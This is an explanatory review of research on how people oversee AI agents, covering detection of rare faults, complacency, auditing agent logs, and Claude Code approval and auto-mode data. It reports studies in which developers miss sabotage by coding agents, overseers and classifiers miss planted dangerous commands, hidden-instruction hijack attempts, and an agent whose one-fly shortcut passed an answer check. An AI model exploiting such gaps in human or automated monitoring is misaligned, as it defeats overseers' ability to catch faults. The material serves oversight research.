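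People who had seen more phishing in training caught more of it in the final test, but they also wrongly flagged more legitimate emails. A later experiment, reported in *Cognitive elements of learning and discriminability in anti-phishing training* (Singh, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2023), compared detailed feedback with being told only whether an answer was right. Detailed feedback made people better at telling phishing from legitimate email, while the share of phishing changed how readily they flagged an email. If this carries over to agents, explaining why an action was faulty should help trainee overseers more than showing them more faults.

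In *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, Cranford, Singh and colleagues reproduced the frequency effect with an instance-based learning model. The model stores each email with its classification, and classifies a new email by how earlier emails with similar wording were classified. It starts with five phishing and five legitimate examples. When it gets feedback, it stores the correct classification, and otherwise it stores its own.

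Training shifts the model's judgements by changing the share of phishing emails in its memory. By the final test it has 60 emails in memory: 10 starting examples, 10 from the first test and 40 from training. If it judged the first test correctly, phishing makes up 28% of its memory after the training with least phishing, 45% after the middle version and 62% after the version with most. The larger this share, the more likely the model is to recall a phishing email when it judges a new one, although only 20% of the emails in the test are phishing.

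Cranford and colleagues ran the model ten times for each of 298 participants, on the emails that participant had seen. The model closely matched the participants' average hits and false alarms but was somewhat too sensitive to how common phishing was in training. It caught fewer phishing emails than people did after training with 25% phishing, and tended to catch more after training with 50% or more.

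The match is weaker evidence for the theory than it looks. With the usual decay parameter of 0.5, the model classified too many emails as legitimate, so Cranford and colleagues set decay to 0. This removed the recency effect, so the model's success supports the theory's claims about frequency and similarity but not those about forgetting. The researchers argue that people bring years of email experience to the task, so a few minutes of forgetting should hardly matter. But most of that past email was legitimate, and when the researchers gave the model more legitimate starting examples, it again classified too many emails as legitimate. They suggest that phishing emails stand out in memory, or that participants expected to see some in an experiment.

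The model also matched the ratings of 97 people in a different email task, but only after the researchers started it with extra phishing examples. *Privileged Learning for Instance Representation in Cognitive Models of Phishing Decisions* reports that measuring similarity with a neural network made such models substantially more accurate.

Levari's result is harder to explain with this kind of model. As blue dots become rarer, a smaller share of the stored cases are blue, so an ambiguous dot should bring "purple" to mind more often. The model therefore predicts that people will call fewer ambiguous dots blue, but they called more of them blue. A modeller might account for this by adding the assumption that people compare each dot with the range of recent dots.

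### Whether these shifts are mistakes

A stricter criterion for rarer faults can be the right response. Suppose a fraction p of an agent's actions are faulty. Flagging an action is worthwhile when the chance that it is faulty, multiplied by the cost of a miss, exceeds the chance that it is sound, multiplied by the cost of a false alarm. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory (evidence that follows two bell curves of equal width), this gives the best criterion:

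c = (1/d′) × ln[ (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss) ]

A neutral criterion (c = 0) is best only if a miss does (1 − p)/p times as much harm as a false alarm, where p is the share of actions that are faulty. This ratio is 9 when 10% of actions are faulty, 99 at 1%, and 999 at 0.1%. If the actual ratio of harms is lower, the overseer should require more evidence before flagging an action, and if it is higher, the overseer should flag more readily.

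Miyazaki's students came close to this standard. He asked them to be fast and accurate, which treats both kinds of error as equally bad. On that basis, and with the sensitivities he measured, the best criteria are 0 when half of the images contain a tool, 0.65 when 10% do and 1.13 when 2% do. The students' criteria were 0.19, 0.76 and 1.24, so they were slightly too strict throughout, but they became stricter by almost exactly the right amount as tools became rarer. These figures are rough because each student saw only ten tools in the rarest condition.

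People who miss a third of rare targets may therefore be doing what the instructions asked. In 1,000 images with 20 tools, these students would miss about 7 tools and raise about one false alarm. With a neutral criterion, they would miss about one tool but raise about 41 false alarms. In a game with no stakes, finding six more tools isn't worth 40 extra false alarms. But people who adjust mainly to how often faults occur may use the same strict criterion in work where a miss is a disaster.

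People can respond to consequences they feel. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that reward reduced the low-prevalence effect. But an overseer usually feels the consequences of a false alarm at once, as a delay or an annoyed colleague, and may never hear about a miss.

By the same calculation, Levari's participants look mistaken. If the consequences of errors stay the same, the best criterion rises as faults become rarer, but the participants lowered theirs. They had been asked to apply a fixed concept, but a flexible one is sometimes useful. Big Think reports that Gilbert, one of Levari's co-authors, gives the example of emergency-room staff, who can reasonably treat a sprained wrist as urgent on a quiet night. An overseer with few serious faults to deal with might similarly turn to small ones, as long as the reports make clear that the standard has changed.

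Habits are harder to justify when they outlast the conditions that produced them. In the skin-lesion study, people who had received feedback while lesions of the target kind were rare remained stricter in the next block of images. Singh's participants learned to flag emails readily during training and kept doing so in a test where phishing was much rarer. An overseer may likewise keep using the old criterion for a while after an agent's failure rate changes.

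Complacency raises a similar dispute. Since a missed failure alone doesn't prove complacency, Neville Moray, an engineering psychologist, argued that researchers must compare how often a person checked with how often it was best to check. A simple case shows how this works. Suppose a check takes k minutes, failures start at a rate of λ per minute, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed wastes L minutes of work. If every check reveals any failure in progress, the best interval between checks is about

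T = √[ 2k/(λL) ]

If a check takes one minute, the agent fails every 800 minutes on average, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed wastes one minute, the best interval between checks is 40 minutes. An ideal overseer would then discover a failure 20 minutes late on average, which could look like neglect to an investigator. If the agent fails 100 times less often, the best interval is only ten times longer, or 400 minutes. An overseer who reduced checks in proportion to the failure rate would wait 4,000 minutes between checks, ten times too long.

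Researchers have tried two ways around this problem. One is to compare people's checking with a calculated best pattern. Parasuraman and his colleagues measured only how many failures people detected, but *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, a separate flight-simulation study, made this comparison. It found that people's checking led to greater losses when the automation was constant and highly reliable, which supports the charge of complacency. The other is to define complacency by where people direct their attention and measure it with eye trackers, so researchers don't have to wait for a failure. But if one person looks at a gauge less than another, that doesn't show that either looked too little. Merritt and colleagues acknowledge that favouring manual tasks may be rational when automation is very reliable.

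### Remedies and their side effects

Many attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed. Peltier and Becker report that forcing people to respond more slowly did not help, and neither did showing half of the display a second before the rest. Letting people correct a hasty answer worked in one study, but later studies did not replicate the result. Becker and colleagues report that showing people which parts of a display they had not yet looked at did not make their searches more thorough.

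Changing the question worked better. Becker and his co-authors describe a study by Taylor and colleagues in which people pointed out the item that most resembled the target, instead of saying whether a target was present. This eliminated the low-prevalence effect, but it also produced a suspect in every display. The effect returned when other researchers added a second step, in which people decided whether the suspect was a target. An auditor could likewise name the most suspicious step in every agent run, but someone would still have to decide which of those steps were faulty.

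Misleading feedback also increases detection. Peltier and Becker describe an experiment in which researchers told people, on 20% of the trials where they had correctly reported no target, that they had missed one. These people caught more real targets and raised more false alarms. An employer who did this to overseers would be deceiving them, and might lose their trust if they found out.

Being watched slightly reduces misses. In a second session, Miyazaki placed two video cameras near each student and said that someone would analyse the recordings. Misses fell from 33.4% to 30.7% when tools appeared in 2% of images, and from 19.0% to 16.5% when they appeared in 10%. The reduction was barely statistically significant, and the gap between common and rare targets did not narrow. False alarms did not change reliably.

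The most promising remedy is to make faults temporarily more common. Wolfe and colleagues inserted short bursts of trials in which half of the displays contained a target and people received feedback. Afterwards, people caught more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

Becker and colleagues compared such a burst with probe trials, which are known targets scattered through the work. In their first experiment, 102 students searched 250 displays, 10% of which contained a target. The researchers added either a burst of 50 trials or 50 probes, with feedback on each. Both increased detection of the real targets by similar amounts. In their eye-tracking experiment, probes raised the hit rate from 68% to 76%, mainly because students looked at the target more often.

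Probes seem to work largely by making people think targets are more common. In a final experiment, probes helped even when students received no feedback on them and could not tell them from ordinary trials. Feedback did seem to help with the kind of target that appeared in only a few probes.

False alarms did not increase reliably in any of the four experiments, and Becker and colleagues take this as a sign of better sensitivity. But false alarms were so rare that a small increase would have been hard to detect. If students had simply lowered their criterion enough to raise hits from 68% to 76%, a false-alarm rate of 1% would have risen only to about 1.8%. The eye-tracking results are better evidence of a real improvement, because students found targets after looking at fewer items.

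The main weakness of probes is that they help people find only what the probes resemble. In the second experiment, students looked for Ts and Os. When every probe contained the same letter, they improved most at detecting that letter and did not improve at detecting the other. *Many phish in the C* (Embrey and Kaivanto, 2022) makes a related point about test emails. A person who spots a fake prize offer may still click on a routine-looking request from a boss, so a single test is weak evidence of how that person would respond to other kinds of attack. Planted faults in an agent's log would probably not prepare an auditor for a new kind of fault introduced by an update.

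Probes also take time, especially when faults are very rare. In Becker's first experiment, probes raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% from a base rate of 1%, a manager would have to plant about 320 faults among 1,000 agent actions. If the hit rate rose by 8 percentage points, the auditor would catch less than one more of the 10 real faults on average. The gain might be larger at such a low base rate, because there are more misses to prevent, but a second reviewer could be a better use of the time. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

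## Experiments with people supervising AI systems and agents

Participants in the search experiments judged images that came with no explanation. An AI agent's work usually comes with reasons and a record of the agent's steps. People can use these to check the work, but a sensible-looking record may also persuade them that faulty work is sound.

### Reading an agent's record

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiments closest to real auditing. Its three studies each had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and records each step in text and screenshots.

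In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, one participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. Participants found the records long and repetitive, and several looked mainly at the final answer.

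The second study tested shorter summaries of finished tasks. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers as wrong with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each summary came with different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. But the flowchart also drew the most attention to the agent's process, and people who accepted wrong answers often explained that the process looked reasonable, which does not rule out mistakes such as misreading a price.

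For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| Measure | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, of 48 | 35 | 37 |
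| Wrong answers accepted, of 24 | 11 | 11 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People found errors faster with the new interface but did not find more of them. Their judgments were slightly more accurate, but only on right answers, two of which people had rejected with the original interface. With the original interface, people were less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, so their doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new interface, they were equally confident in both.

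These estimates are rough because there were so few participants. The time saving could be due to chance, and the rise in misplaced confidence could be anything from negligible to very large. The researchers suspect that the green ticks on the checklist contributed to this rise. They prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's own account, so a step that the agent wrongly reported as complete received a tick. They also note that many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which may have made accuracy more similar between the interfaces. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life.

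Other designers are trying to make records easier to use. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) argues that ordinary logs list what happened without relating it to the user's request, and recommends showing that connection. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a long run as a diagram and lets the user start a new branch from an earlier step, as some of Grunde-McLaughlin's participants had asked to do. Branching should make errors easier to correct, but the user still has to recognise them.

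Choosing when to involve users may not solve the problem of getting them to correct an agent's mistakes. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found, in an experiment with agents that operate a computer, that the oversight strategy affected how many problematic actions users encountered more than how well they corrected them. Technical skill does not guarantee that users will notice problems. *Coding With "Enemy"* (2026) found that most developers working with a coding agent failed to notice sabotage.

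### Growing more confident while checking

An overseer who doubts an answer can look for outside evidence, but this helps less if they give more weight to evidence that supports what they already believe, a tendency called confirmation bias. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) examines this tendency as a problem for scalable oversight, research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

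In their main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then read an answer and explanation by the language model GPT-4 and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. The researchers told participants that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

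After their research, participants were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. The research still helped somewhat, because their confidence rose less over the whole process when the model was wrong than when it was right. A second wave of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer, showed the same pattern.

Participants got 74% of their answers right. Those who also received a list of research questions written by the model scored 73%. If they had accepted every answer from the model, they would have scored 75% and saved about 16 hours of research each.

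Another ten people did the same research without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 for people who saw only the model's answers. Two of the ten did better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, while two scored below 60%. Seeing the model's answer may have helped weak participants and held back strong ones. This is tentative because the group was small and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

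Recchia and his co-authors think participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. For example, someone checking a translation might confirm four words and feel reassured, although the answer depends on a fifth. But some increase in confidence would be reasonable even without bias, because looking for a mistake and finding none is some evidence that the answer is right. On hard questions, the available sources may also mislead even a careful reader. A stronger test would randomly assign some people to do their research before they see the model's answer.

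An earlier experiment by the same team suggests one way to reduce this bias. The researchers asked 192 people four questions each and let them discuss these with a language model. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% that the model achieved alone. Half of the participants first read arguments by the model for both possible answers. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer than the other participants and did better on questions that the model got wrong. However, the researchers had not planned the comparison for those questions, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (73% and 69%).

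These results are less hopeful than those of Bowman and colleagues (2022), who found that people working with a language model outperformed both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data from that study and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The reanalysis suggests that many successful participants did not examine the model's reasoning. They may have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's answer when they didn't.

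People can score well without checking a model's answers if they answer the questions they know and copy the model on the rest. A person who knows 30% of the answers in a quiz with four options per question and guesses the rest scores about 48%. If a model gets 60% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others, copying it instead of guessing raises the person's score to 72%. But if a better model knows everything the person knows, the person adds nothing, and copying does not catch the model's remaining mistakes.

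The reanalysis does not prove that people used this strategy. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, which would make long conversations look harmful. Recchia and colleagues also acknowledge that it does not explain why people outperformed the model on a reading comprehension test in the same study.

Experts judged that only about 40% of the research questions in Recchia and colleagues' main experiment were likely to help a non-expert, so the failure may be partly due to the questions. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues write that their null results apply only to the simple methods and settings they tested and provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general.

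### Failing to notice a decline

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI system gets worse, whereas the reliability of the freelancers' model stayed the same. The system was a diagnostic aid, not an agent. Thirty practising physicians and 18 final-year medical students used it to classify 40 recordings of heartbeats as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

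Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so participants must have given its wrong answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Participants could have judged the AI by how often it disagreed with them. A physician who is right 75% of the time when working alone would disagree with a 90% accurate AI on about 3 recordings in 10, and on 7 or 8 in 10 with an AI that is always wrong. But a physician who takes each disagreement as their own mistake will learn nothing about the AI, and the procedure did not include correct answers after each recording to show who was right.

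Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. This did not help them, although the researchers had expected it to. In the last block, they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Their initial answers did not get worse over the experiment, so many of them must have given up correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their initial answers nevertheless fell.

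Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI, because confidence fell sooner than trust. The evidence for this order is weak. Across both groups, confidence after the AI's advice fell by 0.35 points over the experiment, and trust in the AI fell by 0.37. Trust ratings varied between people at least twice as much as confidence ratings did, so a similar fall in trust would take longer to reach statistical significance.

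The AI's accuracy always fell as the experiment went on, so tiredness may have contributed to the worse results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so it is hard to say whether the pictures or the lower accuracy caused the poor results in that block. The main finding does not depend on that block, because when the AI was right 60% of the time, participants with its help already did worse than participants working alone.

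### Blaming the wrong adviser

When several agents contribute to a result, an overseer who notices a failure must also work out which agent caused it. For example, after a faulty report, the overseer may tighten control over the agent that wrote the text even though the agent that collected the data made the error.

Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this problem with a naval battle game. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to attack, and another recommended how many to send to defend. Each of the 26 players played six games, making up to seven decisions per game, one a minute, and saw the final score at the end of each game.

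After heavy losses, players tended to choose a more defensive strategy in the next game, but they made no comparable shift after large wins. The difference was modest and disappeared when the researchers included small wins and losses. Some of it may reflect players' earlier strategies, since a player who had already put everything into attack could change only by becoming more defensive.

Parakh and Feigh also report that players changed strategy more after bad games than after good ones. This is not in itself an error, since it makes sense to repeat what worked, but they describe players changing the wrong part of their strategy. Players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, whereas the defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and in groups. After a bad game, players often kept their defence as it was and delayed their attack, against the attack adviser's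 usual advice. Parakh and Feigh infer that players blamed the wrong adviser.

The researchers did not ask players directly whom they blamed. Players rated their trust in each adviser and said whether it had given bad advice, but the researchers have not analysed those answers. Learning to delay the attack may also have been sensible. The regression results seem to imply that, among players who balanced attack and defence, 16 of 24 games with an early attack ended badly, compared with 6 of 23 with a late attack. If so, players were following a real pattern in their results, even if attack timing was not the main cause.

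Recency can explain only part of this behaviour. Suppose a player spreads the blame for a result over seven decisions according to how easily each comes to mind. With the usual decay parameter of 0.5 in instance-based learning, the last decision gets 25% of the blame and the first gets 9%. Players would then mainly revise what they did near the end of a game, but these players changed whether they attacked early. Their response to the latest score is consistent with recency across games, but the study compared each game only with the next, so it can't show how much earlier games still mattered.

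Players shifted towards defence after losses, much as people in the button experiments dropped a worsening risk more readily than they took up an improving one. But the players' caution did not correct their main mistake. An overseer who reacts to every failure by adding checks may likewise add them in the wrong place. Players could see a running score throughout the game, so they had more information than someone who hears nothing until a complaint arrives.

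### Accountability for checking

People may also miss errors because nobody expects them to check. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) examined this in six experiments with 1,370 participants, who imagined doing service jobs with AI help. Le and Kunz define complacency as intentionally neglecting to check AI output, a narrower definition than "checking less than the risk warrants".

In the first experiment, participants reviewed four social media posts that an AI had supposedly written for a clothing shop. Two contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was open 24 hours a day. The researchers told some participants to check thoroughly, justify their decisions and send the posts to a manager for review. They told the others that basic checking was enough and that no manager would review the posts.

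People who felt less accountable scored higher on complacency, and people who scored higher accepted more of the faulty posts. Each extra point of complacency raised the odds of accepting the false opening hours by about 75%. An experiment with 160 retail workers found the same two links.

Working conditions mattered in the later experiments:

- Feeling unaccountable was most strongly linked to complacency when the task was complex and the workload was heavy.
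- Complacency went with less willingness to check when people's work depended on a team, but not when they worked independently.
- Complacency made people more likely to go along with the AI's errors when their employer judged them on following procedure, but not when it judged them on results.

The last result suggests that managers should check whether the agent's actions were right, as well as whether the overseer completed the checklist. But judging overseers on results works only if someone eventually discovers the faults.

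The evidence that accountability itself prevents errors is limited. Le and Kunz randomly assigned people to the two sets of instructions, but their main analyses use how accountable people said they felt. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their instructions. Once the analysis took complacency into account, felt accountability had no significant direct effect on accepting the faulty posts. The evidence therefore depends on an indirect effect through complacency, and randomly assigning the instructions does not rule out other explanations for that effect. Le and Kunz acknowledge that imagined jobs can't fully reproduce professional behaviour and call for field experiments.

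In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users described adjusting their oversight to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Sometimes they chose to check less, and sometimes they did not notice at the time that they were checking less. Some kept prompting an AI and approving its actions while paying attention only to whether the final result worked, so counting clicks or messages is a poor way to measure how well someone oversees an agent.

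### Which errors researchers have shown with agents

The table lists the closest experimental evidence for each error.

| Error | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| Accepting faulty work because the process looks reasonable | AI agents, in small studies |
| Feeling surer of faulty work when the record is easier to read | AI agents, in one study of 12 people |
| Missing deliberate sabotage | Coding agents |
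| Growing more confident in a wrong answer while checking it | Answers from a language model |
| Checking less when nobody will ask about it | AI-written texts in imagined jobs |
| Failing to notice that a system has got worse | A diagnostic AI and simple automated aids |
| Blaming the wrong part of a system | AI advisers in a game |
| Recency and primacy effects | Button games, balloon games and simple automated aids |
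| Stricter criteria when faults are rare | Visual search |
| Vigilance decrement | Watching a clock pointer |
| Neglecting automation while doing other tasks | Flight simulators |

Only the studies in the first three rows involve agents, and they concern errors in judging an agent's work at a single point in time. The evidence that overseers misjudge an agent because of its recent record, its first day or the rarity of its faults so far comes from simpler tasks. To test these effects directly, researchers would need to change an agent's failure rate without telling the people who work with it over days or weeks.

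## Records of how people oversee deployed agents

Companies that run agents already have months of records of what people approve and when they interrupt an agent. These records cover real work and far more people than any experiment, but they don't show whether someone should have approved an action.

### Approvals and interruptions

The most detailed records come from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Its default settings used to require users to approve each action, but users could switch to full automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compared users with different amounts of experience. A turn here is the work the agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

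| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The company argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed by the same figures and wrote that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

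Longer turns alone could explain the rise in interruptions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a novice's message typically led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12. If users had a constant 1% chance of interrupting at each action, they would interrupt about 5% of the short turns and 11% of the long ones. Expertise in a task differs from experience with Claude Code, but if experienced users' turns are also longer, those users may watch each action no more closely than beginners do.

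Independent records show a lower and steadier interruption rate. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code users in this group interrupted 4.5% of turns. That rate stayed stable over eight months, even as the share of sessions in which an agent wrote practically all of the saved code rose from under 20% to over 50%. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because a stable average can hide changes in individual users as they gain experience.

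The developers also corrected the agent's work, rejected it or reported a failure after about 46% of their messages. Much of their oversight therefore took place after the agent had stopped, so an interruption rate doesn't measure it.

### Why an approval rate is not a miss rate

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. The company suggests that many users were clicking through by reflex, and points out that users do push back on some things, since they rejected 39% of the agent's plans. But careful users would also reject more plans than commands, because a plan is often a draft that the user expects to revise, while most commands are routine.

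Two users can have the same approval rate even if one catches every dangerous command and the other catches none. Suppose each sees 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous, and rejects 30. The first user rejects all 10 dangerous commands and 20 harmless ones that they would rather handle differently, while the second rejects only harmless commands. Both have an approval rate of 97%. An approval rate proves that someone is missing faults only if faults are more common than rejections. If 5% of commands were faulty, for example, a person who approved 97% would miss at least 40% of the faults.

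To measure how often overseers miss faulty actions, researchers need an independent record of which actions were faulty. They could wait for the consequences, plant known faults, or have reviewers who know the user's intent check a random sample of approved actions. Sampling is slow when faults are rare. If one in 1,000 approved actions is dangerous, reviewers must check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

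Faults that people have already noticed are easier to collect, but they are a biased sample. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test set of 52 real actions in which the agent overstepped. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed. *Looks Fine to Me* avoided this problem by following 71 cases with known silent defects to see whether participants noticed, corrected and verified them.

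Baumann and colleagues had partial ground truth because they ran an automated security scanner on the code that developers saved. It found 0.47 new flaws per 1,000 lines when the agent had written practically everything, compared with 0.12 when people had written all of the code. Users had missed these flaws, but nobody knows how many others they caught before saving, so the figures don't give a miss rate. Users also kept more of the agent's code when it wrote practically everything (65%, compared with 56% when they shared the writing). Baumann and colleagues say this could mean either better code or less scrutiny.

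### Automated review compared with manual review

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In October the company announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps on those plans. It supported the change with two direct comparisons between people and the classifier.

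| Measure | Manual review | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangerous commands blocked | 13.6% | 89% |
| Flagged real sessions with serious harm the user had not asked for | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In the first comparison, 1,053 paid testers worked on code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The company's totals imply the following breakdown.

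| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

These testers caught only 6 of auto mode's 116 misses, so asking them to approve what it had let through would have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This is the closest thing to a direct measurement of approval fatigue. Instance-based learning predicts such a decline, because each harmless prompt adds another reassuring case to memory, but boredom or haste could also cause it. The company doesn't report whether it chose the moment of the switch at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

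The testers had no project at risk, so they may have been less careful than people working on their own code. The hit rate also means little because the company gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment. In tests of an earlier version, the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents, but it missed 17% of the 52 actions in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic wrote then that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

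The second comparison is harder to interpret because it covers only sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, and an AI model graded the harm. If those systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto-mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto-mode sessions. Auto mode would then have the higher rate, the reverse of the result for flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

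Outside firms also tested auto mode but did not compare it with people. It missed 12% of the artificial attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, and 7% after improvements. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack Anthropic's latest models with hidden instructions and never succeeded.

Anthropic designed or commissioned all of these tests. It also sells Claude Code and gains when agents run longer without stopping. It reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. The gap between 13.6% and 89% may still be real, but independent researchers should repeat the experiment with people working on their own projects.

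### Why experienced users approve more

Habit is the most worrying explanation for the rise in automatic approval. Complacency tends to appear when people have other work to do, as developers usually do while an agent runs. Users' settings also fit this explanation. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change or delete almost anything on a computer.

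But delegating more to an agent that works well is also reasonable. Among Anthropic staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In the study of expertise, people who knew more about a task let the agent do more per message and succeeded more often. Novices had a success confirmed by the transcript in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people at intermediate level or above. However, an AI model rated both expertise and success from the transcripts, and Anthropic could not see whether the code worked later.

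The company's preferred explanation is that people move from approving steps to watching and interrupting. If this is right, oversight has changed form without weakening. The reasons for interruptions support this only partly, because many interruptions don't involve catching a fault. Users stopped the agent in 32% of cases to supply missing context or a correction, in 17% because it was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

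The developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues rarely watched their agents and used shortcuts to review the finished work. Some judged it by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the agent's summary. The developers also tended to trust the agent in areas they didn't know. One had released a feature written in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier. The interviews took place in mid-2025 and mostly concerned small tasks, where watching matters less.

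Developers may choose lighter oversight while knowing its risks. In a survey of 21 experienced users reported in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 wanted the agent to check in only at key milestones, yet 13 said subtle bugs that pass review were one of their main worries.

Finally, automatic approval may be more common among experienced users because people who approve automatically are more likely to keep using the product. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and 80 never do. If 12 of the first group and 18 of the second are still using the product months later, the share who approve automatically has risen from 20% to 40%, though nobody has changed their habits. Selection is likely to be strong here because the February study included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before it was published had averaged about five a day.

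These explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Habit and complacency | The same user catches fewer planted faults as experience grows |
| Justified delegation | Faults in approved work stay rare, and users still check costly actions |
| Watching instead of approving | Users catch as many faults by interrupting as they once did by approving |
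| Self-selection | Individual users keep their settings, while those who approve step by step leave |

Logs that followed individuals could test the last prediction straight away. The others require ground truth.

### Oversight in a biology laboratory

Fieldwork can show what logs don't record, such as what overseers look at and why. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026) describes a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code can do ordinary research tasks. The team sets a task, lets an agent run without watching it continuously, and then examines the results and the log.

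The clearest success of auditing came from a task about fruit flies. The agent had to compare how fast the flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. Its answer was close enough to the correct one to pass, but when the researchers went through its steps, they found that it had used only one fly, which happened to move at about the average speed. An auditor who checked only the answer would have approved a method that could fail on the next recording.

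The lead researcher monitored the work with a graph of the movements of a fly's left and right front legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise as the other falls. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds but misses some errors. For example, the programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look right.

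Steering means setting an agent's instructions and limits before it starts. The team argued about how much of the scientific method to put in the prompt. A short prompt left the agent to choose a method and exposed its wrong assumptions. The project's supervisor said a long one might "smuggle a solution" into the test. In one small trial, the agent did slightly better with the long prompt but cost more to run. Detailed instructions can also prevent errors for ordinary users, but writing them uses up the time that delegation was meant to save.

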